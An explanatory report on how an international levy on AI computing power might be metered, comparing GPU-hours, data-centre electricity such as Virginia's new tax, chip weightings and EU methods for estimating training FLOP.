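# Metering computing power as the base for an international AI levy

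## What a levy on computing power would charge for

A levy on computing power, or compute tax, is a charge on the processing used to build and run artificial intelligence (AI). Most people who argue about one in 2026 mean a national tax. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), a commentary from ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes such a tax, traces the American debate to 2017, when Bill Gates proposed taxing robots to make up for the taxes that displaced workers would no longer pay. Under a less developed proposal, many countries would collect a small levy on computing power to fund an international body that would oversee AI.

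Suppose a company rents 1,000 AI chips from a data-centre operator for a 30-day month. The operator reserves the chips day and night, so it bills the company for 720,000 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one AI chip allocated to a customer for one hour. At an invented price of $2 per GPU-hour, the rent is $1.44 million. The operator then adds an international AI levy of 1 cent per GPU-hour, or $7,200, to the invoice. It collects the levy with the rent and pays it to its own government, which passes some or all of it to the international body.

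### The parts of a levy

Each element of that extra line has a name in tax law. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish the base (what is taxed) from the rate (the amount per unit of the base), and the taxpayer, whom the law makes liable, from the remitter, who hands the money to the government. With a sales tax, the buyer is liable and the shop remits. On the imagined invoice, the base is the GPU-hour, the rate is 1 cent, and the taxpayer is the company renting the chips. The operator is the collection agent, a party legally required to collect a levy from others and pass it on.

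Whether anyone can measure the levy's base does not depend on who bears the cost once prices have adjusted, or on whether governments should tax AI at all.

The OECD defines taxes as "compulsory, unrequited payments to the general government or to a supranational authority", a definition Faivre and Cen quote. Unrequited means the payer gets nothing particular in return. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, earns roughly 95 per cent of its income from fees for services such as processing international patent applications, according to the United Nations University (2026). A levy differs from those fees because a company that rents chips would get no such service from an AI oversight body.

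The international levies that work charge for things that are easy to count. United Nations University describes the airline ticket levy that has helped to fund Unitaid, a global health agency, since 2006. Airlines add a surcharge when they sell a ticket, higher for business and first class, and pass the money to national authorities. In France, the civil aviation directorate collects it and transfers it to a dedicated development fund. The French levy raised around €370 million in 2023, of which €210 million went to Unitaid. Airlines already issue a ticket for every passenger, so the levy requires no new system of measurement.

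The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which pay for damage from tanker spills, collect money under a treaty directly from companies that receive more than 150,000 tons of oil in a member state in a year, with no retailer in between. A compute levy could work either way. Cloud providers could collect it, as airlines collect theirs, or the biggest users of chips could pay it directly, as the oil receivers do.

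The rate can take two forms. A per-unit charge is a fixed sum for each physical unit. Finland's general electricity tax, for example, is 2.24 cents per kilowatt-hour, though data centres have historically paid a lower rate of 0.05 cents, according to IBFD's *European Direct Taxation of AI Data Mining Centers or the Lack Thereof* (2025). A percentage charge, which tax lawyers call ad valorem, is a share of the price. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes one for AI services. At 10 per cent, a provider that bills $1 owes 10 cents.

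On the imagined invoice, a levy of 1 cent per GPU-hour and a levy of 0.5 per cent of the rent both yield $7,200. If the rental price changes, the two amounts will differ, because only the second levy depends on the price.

| Case | GPU-hours | Rent | Levy at 1 cent per GPU-hour | Levy at 0.5% of rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original month | 720,000 | $1.44 million | $7,200 | $7,200 |
| Rental price halves | 720,000 | $0.72 million | $7,200 | $3,600 |
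| New chips, twice as fast and twice the price, so 500 do the job | 360,000 | $1.44 million | $3,600 | $7,200 |

A percentage charge also needs a reliable price to apply to. A company that runs its own chips pays no rent, and a corporate group that rents from its own subsidiary can choose the price. The per-unit charge avoids that problem but treats slow and fast chips alike.

### What there is to count

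People use "compute" loosely. Lawfare, an American legal publication, uses the word for both the specialised chips in data centres and the amount of computational resources that go into a model. A levy has to be based on either the stock of equipment or the work done over time. The economist Brian Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, defines the tax as a levy on computational resources and gives GPU hours and processing power as examples. Charging for GPU hours would produce quite different bills from charging for processing power.

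A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that carries out many simple calculations at once. An hour on an AI chip that is not strictly a GPU also counts as a GPU-hour. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. The number of FLOPs measures the work done, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip can work.

Suppose each chip on the invoice has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, or a million billion operations a second. At that speed, the 1,000 chips would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP over the month. Real jobs run below peak speed because chips wait for data and for one another. If the company's utilisation (the share of peak speed that a job achieves) is 40 per cent, the chips perform about 10^24 FLOP. At 20 per cent they perform half that, but the company still uses 720,000 GPU-hours.

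The chips may be doing one of two broad kinds of work, training or inference. Training sets or changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference runs the finished model to produce output, such as a chatbot's answer to a question. Providers of language models usually bill for inference in tokens, pieces of text that are often only part of a word. The imagined invoice does not list tokens because the operator rents out chips to a customer, who sells the text. Irwin and colleagues say that large cloud companies already collect data on how much computing a customer uses and for what type of workload. Their scheme would require those companies to record tokens as well.

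The records that exist also depend on how a company gets its computing power. If it rents computing power in a cloud provider's data centres, the provider issues an invoice much like the one above. If it buys chips and places them in another firm's building, an arrangement known as colocation, the landlord typically bills for space and electricity and has no commercial reason to know what the chips are doing. If it runs its own data centre, the electricity supplier may be the only outsider with a meter on the site.

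### Who has proposed an international charge

Laurence Tubiana, who helped to craft the Paris climate agreement and heads the European Climate Foundation, has suggested taxing AI to raise money for climate adaptation. She belongs to the Global Solidarity Levies Task Force, which looks for new charges to finance climate and development work. Mark Gongloff, a Bloomberg columnist, reported her suggestion in the Taipei Times and added that the task force had said little about AI before. He gives no base or rate for the tax, and when he discusses how it might work, he writes about carbon emissions. He also reports an objection from Robert Bikel of Pepperdine University that if the tax is too high, technology companies will build their data centres in a jurisdiction that does not charge it.

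The task force has gone much further with cryptocurrencies. It commissioned an expert panel whose report, *Toward a Crypto Solidarity Levy*, was the subject of a webinar in July 2026, according to the Addis Tax Initiative's *Cryptocurrency solidarity levies*. Tubiana's idea does not seem to have led to comparable work on AI.

The closest thing to a rate appears in the United Nations Secretary-General's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). It describes a consortium of big technology platforms that would give a small share of the value of "relevant technology transactions", for example 0.01 to 0.05 per cent, to a Global Fund for AI. The Secretary-General cites Unitaid's ticket charge as an inspiration, but this contribution would be "donation-based rather than taxation-based". It would also be based on money, not computation. The fund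 would help poorer countries build up skills, data and computing capacity, and oversight is not among its purposes.

António Guterres put the target for the Global AI Fund at $3 billion at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (UN Geneva, 2026). To raise that much, the platforms would need $6 trillion of qualifying transactions at the higher rate of 0.05%, or $30 trillion at the lower rate of 0.01%. Guterres has since said he will soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*.

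Other international proposals use a different tax base or specify none. An International Monetary Fund article, published by Global Issues as *Carbon Emissions from AI and Crypto are Surging* (2024), recommends using tax policy to curb data centres' emissions. Saadoun (2026), in *Taxing Tech in Age of AI Could Fund Human Rights*, proposes using a UN tax treaty to tax multinational technology companies' AI profits. Irwin and colleagues want a "coalition of the willing" to adopt token taxes together, since a single small country could not withstand American or Chinese pressure. The revenue would go to the countries where people use the AI. Judging by the Thai newspaper report *IMF ถกภาษีเอไอ* (bangkokbiznews, 2026), participants at the IMF's 2026 meetings were still debating whether to tax chips, computing power or the use of AI services.

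*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an International AI Agency that would harmonise and monitor national rules, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. Those rules could include usage reports from data centres. A levy would need roughly the same reports, though Belfield wants them for regulation. A survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), places international proposals of this sort "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage". It adds that they depend on tools that do not yet exist in a form fit for governance, including on-chip metering, which counts computation inside the chip.

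As of December 2026, no government, UN body or research group appears to have published a design for a compute levy that would fund an AI agency. The detailed designs of 2026 are national. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sets out options for American local, state and federal governments and names who would pay under each heading: data-centre operators, chip importers, AI companies or employers. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a tax of 50 per cent of certain AI companies' equity, payable in shares (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). The United States also has token-tax bills, a data-centre tax proposal from Senator Ron Wyden and, in Virginia, a tax on data centres' electricity use. In Australia, David Pocock wants a 5 per cent levy on AI data centres (The Point, *'Imagine siding with the tech bros'*).

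Moving from a national levy to an international one may be difficult. United Nations University reports that attempts to copy the airline levy, including one for the UN's fund for climate loss and damage, have not yet succeeded.

### Five tests for a levy base

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, said in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) that "if you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble." Faivre and Cen ask that a base be measurable and verifiable. For a levy that crosses borders, it helps to split these two requirements into five tests: the quantity should be observable, attributable to a payer, comparable across hardware and countries, stable as technology changes, and hard to misreport.

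A quantity is observable if somebody other than the payer records it in the normal course of business. Electricity is easy to observe in this sense because utilities meter it. However, the meter cannot separate the electricity used for AI from the rest of the building's use, and Faivre and Cen point out that "AI-related" electricity is itself hard to define. Search results can later become training data, for example, so it is unclear whether the electricity used to produce them counts.

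Attribution means assigning each unit to one liable party. Faivre and Cen list the AI developer, the deployer, the data-centre operator, the cloud provider and the downstream user as possible taxpayers. If the company on the imagined invoice sublets its 1,000 chips to forty start-ups, a carelessly drafted law could tax the same GPU-hour twice or not at all.

Counts are not comparable when the same number can stand for different amounts of computing or text. An hour on an old chip and an hour on a new one both count as one GPU-hour. Tokens have the same weakness. Irwin and colleagues note that the number of tokens in the same sentence varies with the language and with the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into pieces. A flat charge per token would therefore tax some languages more heavily than others, so they propose separate rates.

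In an example from Irwin and colleagues, a model uses a certain number of FLOP to write 1,000 tokens of code for a website. Its maker then improves the software so that the same 1,000 tokens take half as many operations. A charge on FLOP falls by half, while a charge on tokens stays the same. They count this instability against FLOP because the customer receives the same value. That seems right if the levy is supposed to track economic value, but less clearly so if it is supposed to track computing. Either way, if an agency depends on the levy to meet its budget, member states must keep renegotiating the rate unless total use grows fast enough to compensate.

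Misreporting is harder when someone else has an interest in the true figure. A cloud provider wants to bill for every hour and its customer wants to pay only for the hours it received, so both check the hours on a genuine rental invoice. Token counts lack this check. Irwin and colleagues describe a company that overcharges its users while under-reporting to the authorities, which it can do because nobody else sees how the model generated its answer. The incentive to misreport also grows with the amount owed. At 1 cent per GPU-hour, hiding half of the imagined invoice saves $3,600, which is hardly worth a fraud. A company running a million chips all year would owe $87.6 million and could save $43.8 million by hiding half its hours.

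A tax on computing power needs a more precise measurement than a legal threshold does. The EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order 14110, since revoked, both set thresholds for training compute, measured in FLOP, as a proxy for a model's capability and risk. Suppose a legal duty begins at 10^25 FLOP and a developer estimates its training run at 5 × 10^25, accurate to within a factor of two. The true figure lies between 2.5 × 10^25 and 10^26, so the duty applies even without a better estimate. At a hypothetical tax rate of $1 per 10^20 FLOP, however, the bill could be anywhere from $250,000 to $1 million. The developer would have an incentive to use the counting method that gives the lower figure, and a competitor that counted more strictly would pay more for the same work.

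Tax law can deal with rough figures by fixing them in advance. Irwin and colleagues borrow the "norm" tax from Norway, under which a company pays on a standard quantity if an auditor cannot verify the company's own count. A levy on computing power might similarly assume that each chip of a given type performs a set number of operations a month. That would settle most arguments about measurement, but a company would owe as much for an idle chip as for one that ran all month.

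## Counting GPU-hours and electricity

A levy on GPU-hours charges a company for the time it holds an AI chip, even when the chip is idle. The law therefore has to define when a customer holds a chip.

A chip is reserved when the provider sets it aside for a customer, allocated when the customer starts a machine that uses it, and busy only while it is calculating. On the imagined invoice, the company had machines running on all 1,000 chips for the whole month, so reserved and allocated hours both came to 720,000, but busy hours could have been far fewer.

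Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded the state of 756 Nvidia chips in a university AI cluster every second for 31 days. In jobs that lasted at least two hours, the chips were active for 61 per cent of the allocated time. A program was loaded but did almost nothing for another 15 per cent, and no program was loaded for the remaining 24 per cent. Commercial operators may keep their chips busier, since a university cluster handles a wide mix of experiments. Chips tend to be idle more often in interactive work. *NotebookOS* (2025) found that people who wrote and ran code step by step in online notebooks left their reserved chips idle more than 81 per cent of the time.

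Charging only for busy hours, which might look fairer, would cut the levy on the imagined invoice from $7,200 to $4,392 at 61 per cent use, but "busy" is hard to define. Nvidia's usual monitoring tool shows whether any program is running on a chip, not how much of the chip it uses. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) notes that a job using one of the 108 processing units on an A100 chip can show up as 100 per cent. Using a finer measure, the paper found that a university cluster of 319 chips used 29 per cent of its processing units on average, even while half the jobs that needed several chips waited about two days or more to start. A tax on busy time would require an agreed measure and monitoring software on every customer's machines. It would also let a company hoard idle chips without paying tax on them.

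### What a cloud bill records

Cloud bills precisely record reserved and allocated time. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, charges the full on-demand rate for reserved capacity, billed by the second, even if the customer runs nothing on it. AWS's *Capacity Reservation pricing and billing* gives the example of a customer who reserves 20 servers and runs 15. The bill shows 15 active servers and 5 unused ones.

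That bill is measured in servers, so a collection agent would have to multiply by the number of chips in each. If each of the 20 servers held eight AI chips, a 30-day month would come to 115,200 GPU-hours including the idle servers and 86,400 excluding them. A levy should probably include the idle servers, because the provider bills for them and no other customer can use them. Such reservations can tie up a lot of hardware. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) cites a study of Alibaba's clusters in which reservations were one of the main reasons whole chips stood idle.

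The law would also need to specify which lines of the bill to count. AWS's detailed usage report lists total reserved capacity and also its used and unused parts, so a levy on all three would charge for every reserved hour twice. If a customer cancels a reservation for a future date, the cancellation fee appears under the same usage label as idle capacity, although the customer never had access to a chip.

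Several accounts can share one capacity reservation. Under the rules in AWS's *Assign billing of your shared Amazon EC2 On-Demand Capacity Reservations* (2024), each account pays for the capacity it uses, and the owner pays for any unused capacity unless another account has agreed to pay for it. This suits a levy well because every hour is billed to one account.

GPU-hours are harder to count when customers share a chip. Nvidia's hardware can divide a chip into fixed partitions, and a provider could rent each one to a different customer. If seven customers each rent a seventh of a chip for an hour, the levy should count one GPU-hour in total, not seven. Nvidia's hardware can also run several programs at once without fixed partitions, which leaves no obvious fractions to charge for. The simplest rule would be to charge the provider for the whole chip and let it divide the cost among its customers.

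Long-term contracts separate payment from use. AWS's *How billing works with Reserved Instances* describes a discount for customers who commit to paying for a whole term "regardless of actual use", with the option to pay in full upfront. Some of these commitments lower the price without reserving a particular machine, so AWS can rent the hardware to somebody else when the customer does not need it. A levy on both committed and rented hours would then charge twice for the same chip. It is safer to count hours as the provider delivers them, no matter when the customer pays.

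### Weighting old and new chips

An unweighted levy charges the same for an hour on a fast chip as on a slow one, so it favours whoever has the newest hardware. A government could correct for this by converting every GPU-hour into standard chip-hours, where one standard chip-hour is an hour on a chosen reference chip.

The conversion requires a measure of how much more a new chip can do than an older one. Two candidates are peak speed and memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the chip's memory and its calculating circuits. When a language model writes text, the chip must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory, so bandwidth often limits how fast it can produce text more than peak speed does.

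If Nvidia's Blackwell chip is the standard for counting GPU-hours, the conversion ratio for its successor, Rubin, depends on what is measured. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, Rubin has about 3.5 times the peak speed of the Blackwell chip in Nvidia's GB200 systems when both use compact 4-bit numbers, but only about 1.6 times with more precise 16-bit numbers. Its memory bandwidth is about 2.8 times as high. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* reports a fivefold gain in peak speed for inference.

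The table shows the monthly levy on 1,000 chips of each kind at 1 cent per standard chip-hour.

| Measure used for the weight | Standard chips per Rubin | Levy on 1,000 Blackwells | Levy on 1,000 Rubins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $7,200 | $7,200 |
| Peak speed, 16-bit | 1.6 | $7,200 | $11,520 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.8 | $7,200 | $20,160 |
| Peak speed, 4-bit | 3.5 | $7,200 | $25,200 |
| Peak speed, 4-bit inference | 5 | $7,200 | $36,000 |

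A government could lower the rate if a weighting raised too much, but companies would still care which weighting it chose. Suppose it always sets the rate to raise $14,400 from these 2,000 chips. The company with the Rubins pays half of that with no weighting, 74 per cent if chips are weighted by bandwidth and 83 per cent if they are weighted by inference speed.

The speed on a chip's data sheet depends on what the manufacturer assumes. SemiAnalysis notes that Nvidia quotes its older H100 chip at about 1,979 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, although the figure for ordinary calculations is 989 trillion. The higher number assumes that the chip can skip half the multiplications because they involve zeros. Manufacturers have so far had reason to advertise high figures, but a levy proportional to peak speed would lead the customers who owed it to want low ones.

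Even the definition of one chip is unclear. A Rubin GPU has two large pieces of silicon, called dies, in a single package. SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia intended to count each die as a GPU, so a rack of 72 packages would have had 144 GPUs. Tom's Hardware describes the rack as having 72 GPUs. At 1 cent per unweighted GPU-hour, a month's levy on that rack is about $518 if the law counts packages and $1,037 if it counts dies.

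Weights will become harder to set as chip designs diverge. Nvidia's latest systems can include Groq chips next to the Rubin GPUs. A Groq chip keeps its data in memory on the chip itself, without the separate high-bandwidth memory that a GPU uses. A levy that counted only the bandwidth of separate memory would therefore charge nothing for a Groq chip. If it counted the Groq chip's on-chip memory, the charge would be nearly seven times that for a Rubin, because the on-chip memory moves 150 terabytes a second and Rubin's separate memory moves 22. Yet each Groq chip holds so little data that a large model has to be spread across a great many of them.

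Comparing chips by peak speed has a similar problem. FuriosaAI, a South Korean chip company, builds its processors around a larger basic operation than the matrix multiplications of a GPU. Etched, an American start-up, wires the calculations of one family of AI models directly into the silicon. An operation on one of these chips is a different amount of work from an operation on a GPU, so the ratio of their peak speeds does not mean much.

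Testing every chip on a fixed set of tasks would measure real performance more closely, but manufacturers would soon tune their chips to the tests. A published table that gives each chip model one weight and keeps it for several years is probably the most workable option. The weights would be rough, and manufacturers would lobby over them, but every payer and auditor would use the same ones. Weighted hours would measure the capacity a customer held. Calculating how many operations the chips performed would also require an estimate of utilisation.

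### What one cent an hour would raise

Suppose the levy covers one million standard chips and customers hold all of them all year. A year has 8,760 hours, so the base is 8.76 billion GPU-hours. At 1 cent per GPU-hour, the levy yields $87.6 million.

If the million chips were Rubins and Blackwell remained the standard, the same rate would raise about $245 million if chips were weighted by bandwidth, or $307 million if they were weighted by 4-bit peak speed. An agency's budget would therefore depend heavily on a single weight in a technical table. Raising the $3 billion that Guterres wants for the Global AI Fund would require about 34 million standard chips at 1 cent an hour. With one million standard chips, the rate would have to be about 34 cents, or 17 per cent of the hypothetical $2 rent.

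### Chips that do other work

The same hardware can run a chatbot, simulate a molecule or render a film scene. In the cluster that Sheinberg and colleagues studied, the chemistry and chemical engineering departments held 61 per cent of the reserved chip time and computer science held 5 per cent. Some of the chemists may have been running AI models, since machine learning is now common in their field, but the department's name does not show whether they were.

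A chip's type does not show whether the chip is being used for AI. Of the 756 chips that Lei and colleagues monitored in an AI cluster, 252 were A6000 and RTX 6000 Ada cards, which Nvidia sells mainly for professional graphics. A film studio could use the same cards only for rendering.

A government could tax every hour on a listed chip, which is easy to administer but makes climate scientists and animators pay for AI oversight. If it exempted non-AI work, it would have to find out what each customer was running. Exempting certain payers, such as universities, would be easier to check than exempting certain uses, but it would also leave some AI research untaxed.

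A household that used one consumer graphics card for ten hours of gaming a week would owe $5.20 a year at 1 cent an hour, surely less than the cost of collecting it. A minimum fleet size would exempt such households, much as the oil pollution funds exempt small receivers of oil. The law would have to combine the holdings of related companies, or a large operator could avoid the levy by splitting its fleet into small ones.

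The levy should cover specialised AI chips that are not GPUs, such as Google's TPUs, since exempting them would reward companies for switching to them. These chips need their own weights for converting hours of use into GPU-hours. For example, the American company Cerebras makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer, which manufacturers normally cut into dozens of chips, so counting an hour on that processor as one GPU-hour would make little sense.

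### Virginia's tax on data-centre electricity

Electricity avoids many of these arguments, because utilities already meter it and a kilowatt-hour is the same everywhere. Since 1 July 2026, Virginia has charged data-centre operators 1.1 cents for every kilowatt-hour they consume, under a tax that runs for two years. Wingfield (2026), in *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*, calls it the first of its kind and a compromise, since legislators had considered ending the sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment but kept it.

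The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) covers facilities that mainly store, manage and process digital data and have equipment to handle at least one megawatt of power and cooling. Anyone who owns, operates or occupies such a facility counts as an operator. If a facility has several operators, whoever is responsible for the utility account must pay. The utility adds the tax to the bill as a separate line and passes the money to the State Corporation Commission, the state's utility regulator.

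Operators that generate their own power owe the same rate, so they cannot avoid the tax by installing gas turbines on site. They pay the commission directly and report their usage every quarter to the state's environmental agency, which must verify it with the commission. Self-generated power is easier to misreport because the operator supplies the figure.

Virginia keeps at most $600 million a year and refunds the rest, after administrative costs, in proportion to what each operator paid. Donnellan (2026), in *Virginia's power tax exposes policy trade-offs*, calculates that reaching the cap would take about 54.5 terawatt-hours of consumption, an average load of 6.23 gigawatts. A data centre with a maximum load of 100 megawatts, running at 90 per cent of that load, would owe about $8.7 million a year before any refund. If consumption rose to 70 terawatt-hours, the refunds would lower the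 effective rate to roughly 0.86 cents per kilowatt-hour. An international agency with a fixed budget could use the same cap and refunds to keep its income steady as computing grew.

Revenue has been slow to arrive. The commission told legislators in October that the first two months should have produced about $100 million, but the state had collected about $26 million, as Scott (2026) reported in *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly*. October's $66.5 million brought the total for the first four months of the fiscal year to $91.4 million, against $600 million projected for the full year, according to Schmidt (2026), in *Virginia runs $394 million ahead of revenue forecast through October*. Utilities know how much power each account uses, but someone still has to identify which accounts belong to data centres as the law defines them. Delays in identifying them might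 explain part of the shortfall, as might an optimistic forecast.

Other governments tax data centres' electricity differently. North Carolina has ended an exemption, so affected data centres now pay its combined 7 per cent sales tax on the power they buy, according to Grant Thornton's *North Carolina and Virginia address taxation of data centers*. Virginia's tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour is higher than North Carolina's whenever electricity costs less than 15.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Donnellan reports that Sweden and Norway have also ended their reduced rates for data centres and that Finland was due to do so in July 2026. An international levy could therefore use meters and tax offices that several countries already have.

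### What a kilowatt-hour leaves out

Virginia's tax applies equally to a hall of AI chips and a hall of servers holding bank records or family photographs, because the meter covers the whole building. Ramzanali reasonably classes electricity taxes as charges on data centres, and token taxes as charges on AI companies and products. Lei and colleagues cite an estimate that chips use only about 41 per cent of the power even in a cluster devoted to AI. The rest goes to uses such as other server parts, networking and cooling.

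The figures are even less clear for shared buildings, where a landlord who rents space to a bank and an AI company may have one utility account for both. Donnellan expects operators in this position to review their contracts and their submeters, the meters that measure each tenant's share. Submeters could measure how much power the AI company's racks draw, but not what the chips in them are doing.

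Energy use does not closely match the amount of computing done either. One chip that Lei and colleagues measured drew around 110 watts while a program was loaded but inactive, and about 35 watts once the program had ended. Across the long jobs in their study, chips used 17 per cent of the energy while doing little or nothing.

Newer chips also perform more operations per kilowatt-hour. Suppose a new chip draws twice as much power as an old one and performs 3.5 times as many operations. An electricity tax would then be 43 per cent lower for the same computation. That helps if the aim is to save energy, but the income of an AI oversight agency funded by the tax would lag behind the activity it oversees. A data centre in a hot country would also pay more than one in Finland for identical work, because it needs more power for cooling.

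Even so, an electricity tax can raise a lot of money. If each of the 1,000 chips on the imagined invoice draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, together they use 1.44 million kilowatt-hours in a month. Virginia would charge $15,840 in tax on that use, more than twice the $7,200 that the international levy would add.

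## Counting operations

A levy on operations would charge for the calculations themselves, not for chip time or electricity. Its appeal is that a company training a given model would owe roughly the same whether it used old chips or new ones, in a cold country or a hot one. But nobody bills for operations, so the company has to calculate the number from other figures, and a tax authority has to decide whether to accept the result.

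The EU has published the most official instructions for this calculation. Under the AI Act, developers take on extra duties once a model's training passes 10^25 FLOP, so they need a way to tell whether it has. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives two methods, one based on the chips and one based on the model's design. The guidelines are not legally binding, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

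The Commission wrote the annex for a threshold. The examples below show how its methods would work in a tax, using the earlier hypothetical rate of $1 per 10^20 FLOP.

### Starting from the chips

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the number of operations, N the number of chips, L the time they run, in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

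One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 1 billion parameters. Its developer reported using 370,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which is 1.332 billion chip-seconds. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and the Commission assumes a utilisation of 50 per cent. Multiplying these figures gives about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, on which the levy would be $6,587.

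The GPU-hours come from the developer's records and the peak speed from a data sheet, but the 50 per cent utilisation rate is an assumption. At 30 per cent, the same GPU-hours produce 3.95 × 10^23 FLOP and the levy falls to $3,952.

| Utilisation | Operations (FLOP) | Levy at $1 per 10^20 FLOP | Levy at 1 cent per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6 × 10^23 | $2,635 | $3,700 |
| 30% | 4.0 × 10^23 | $3,952 | $3,700 |
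| 50% | 6.6 × 10^23 | $6,587 | $3,700 |
| 60% | 7.9 × 10^23 | $7,904 | $3,700 |

Every row in the table is realistic. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, puts the usual range for training language models at 20 to 60 per cent. *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, gives 30 to 50 per cent for large training runs. Individual runs differ a good deal, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* lists 25 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 56.5 per cent for Google's LaMDA.

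Better software reduces the time that chips spend waiting for data and for one another, so a levy on operations would charge a skilled engineering team more per GPU-hour than a less skilled one. That is fair if the levy is meant to be proportional to the computation done.

Keeping records of utilisation is also hard. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, something breaks about every 30 minutes, and Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster instead of requiring a log from every chip. A tax auditor would then check a single percentage calculated by the taxpayer.

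### Starting from the model

The architecture method does not need to know anything about the chips:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens it processes during training.

The 6 is the number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model takes in a token and predicts what comes next, using each parameter in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass then works out how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. It goes back through the model's layers, and each layer requires two calculations, each about as large as the forward one. The first finds how the layer's parameters affected the error. The second finds how the layer's inputs affected it, which is needed for the calculations in the preceding layer. The backward pass therefore adds four operations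 per parameter, for a total of six.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which the Commission cites for the formula, uses this reasoning, as does *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025). Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about two operations per parameter per token.

In the Commission's first example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trains on 3.3 trillion tokens. Six times the product of these two numbers is 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which incurs a levy of $752.

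D has to mean tokens processed, not tokens in the dataset. Another model in the annex has 2.6 billion parameters. Its developer trained it on a dataset of 61 billion tokens and went through the dataset 164 times, so it processed about 10 trillion tokens and would owe a levy of roughly $1,560. If a law defined D as the size of the dataset, the developer would owe less than $10.

The formula also leaves out some of the operations in attention, the mechanism language models use to relate each token to the tokens before it. The number of these operations grows with the length of the text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* omits them because they are a small share of the total when the model's width, the number of values that represent each token inside the model, is much larger than one-twelfth of the text's length in tokens.

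The Commission's version of this condition, in a footnote, compares the text's length with the number of parameters instead of the width. Practically every language model passes that test, since even a model with a billion parameters would fail it only on texts of around 12 billion tokens. The original test is much stricter. For a model of standard design with a width of 4,096, the true number of operations would be about 17 per cent higher than the formula gives on texts of 8,192 tokens, and more than three and a half times what it gives on texts of 131,072 tokens.

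In practice the gap has been small, because developers have done most of their training on shorter texts. Meta did only about 5 per cent of Llama 3.1 405B's training on very long texts. For this model, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count, and reasonably call the discrepancy small. At the hypothetical rate, using the simple formula would still save Meta $26,000, and it would save far more for a developer that trained mostly on long documents.

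### Models that use only some of their parameters

The Commission's formula is for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design instead, which sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, or experts. Erben and colleagues therefore count only the active parameters, those that a token passes through.

Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for any one token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. With only the active parameters, the formula gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP and a levy of $36,000. With all the parameters, it gives 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP and a levy of $540,000. The model would be well under the EU's threshold by the first count but over it by the second.

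A levy on operations should count only active parameters, since the idle experts perform no operations. But the developer then has to tell the tax authority how many experts each token uses and how large they are. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation partly because companies may regard such details, and the size of their datasets, as trade secrets.

A similar adjustment applies when a company adapts an existing model by changing only a few of its parameters. The company can skip calculating how to change the rest, so those parameters need about four operations per token instead of six. A levy based on six operations for every parameter would overcharge the company by up to half.

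### When the two methods disagree

With complete information, both methods should give similar answers. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two results differed by at most a factor of two, even when the researchers had to guess some of the inputs. They suggest that a regulator ask for both results and treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that a developer has broken the rules.

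The Commission's own example shows that the methods can give very different results. The annex gives no token count for the model with 370,000 GPU-hours. This model has 1 billion parameters, so it would have to process about 110 trillion tokens for the architecture formula to match the 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP estimated from GPU-hours. The largest token count in the annex is 36 trillion. With that many tokens, the formula would give 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and the chips would have run at about 16 per cent of their peak. The assumed 50 per cent may be too high, or the chips may have spent part of their time on work that the formula leaves out.

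The Commission did not need to settle this because both results exceed 10^23 FLOP, the lower threshold that the example was meant to help justify and above which it generally treats a model as general-purpose. A tax office, however, would have to choose between $6,587 and $2,160.

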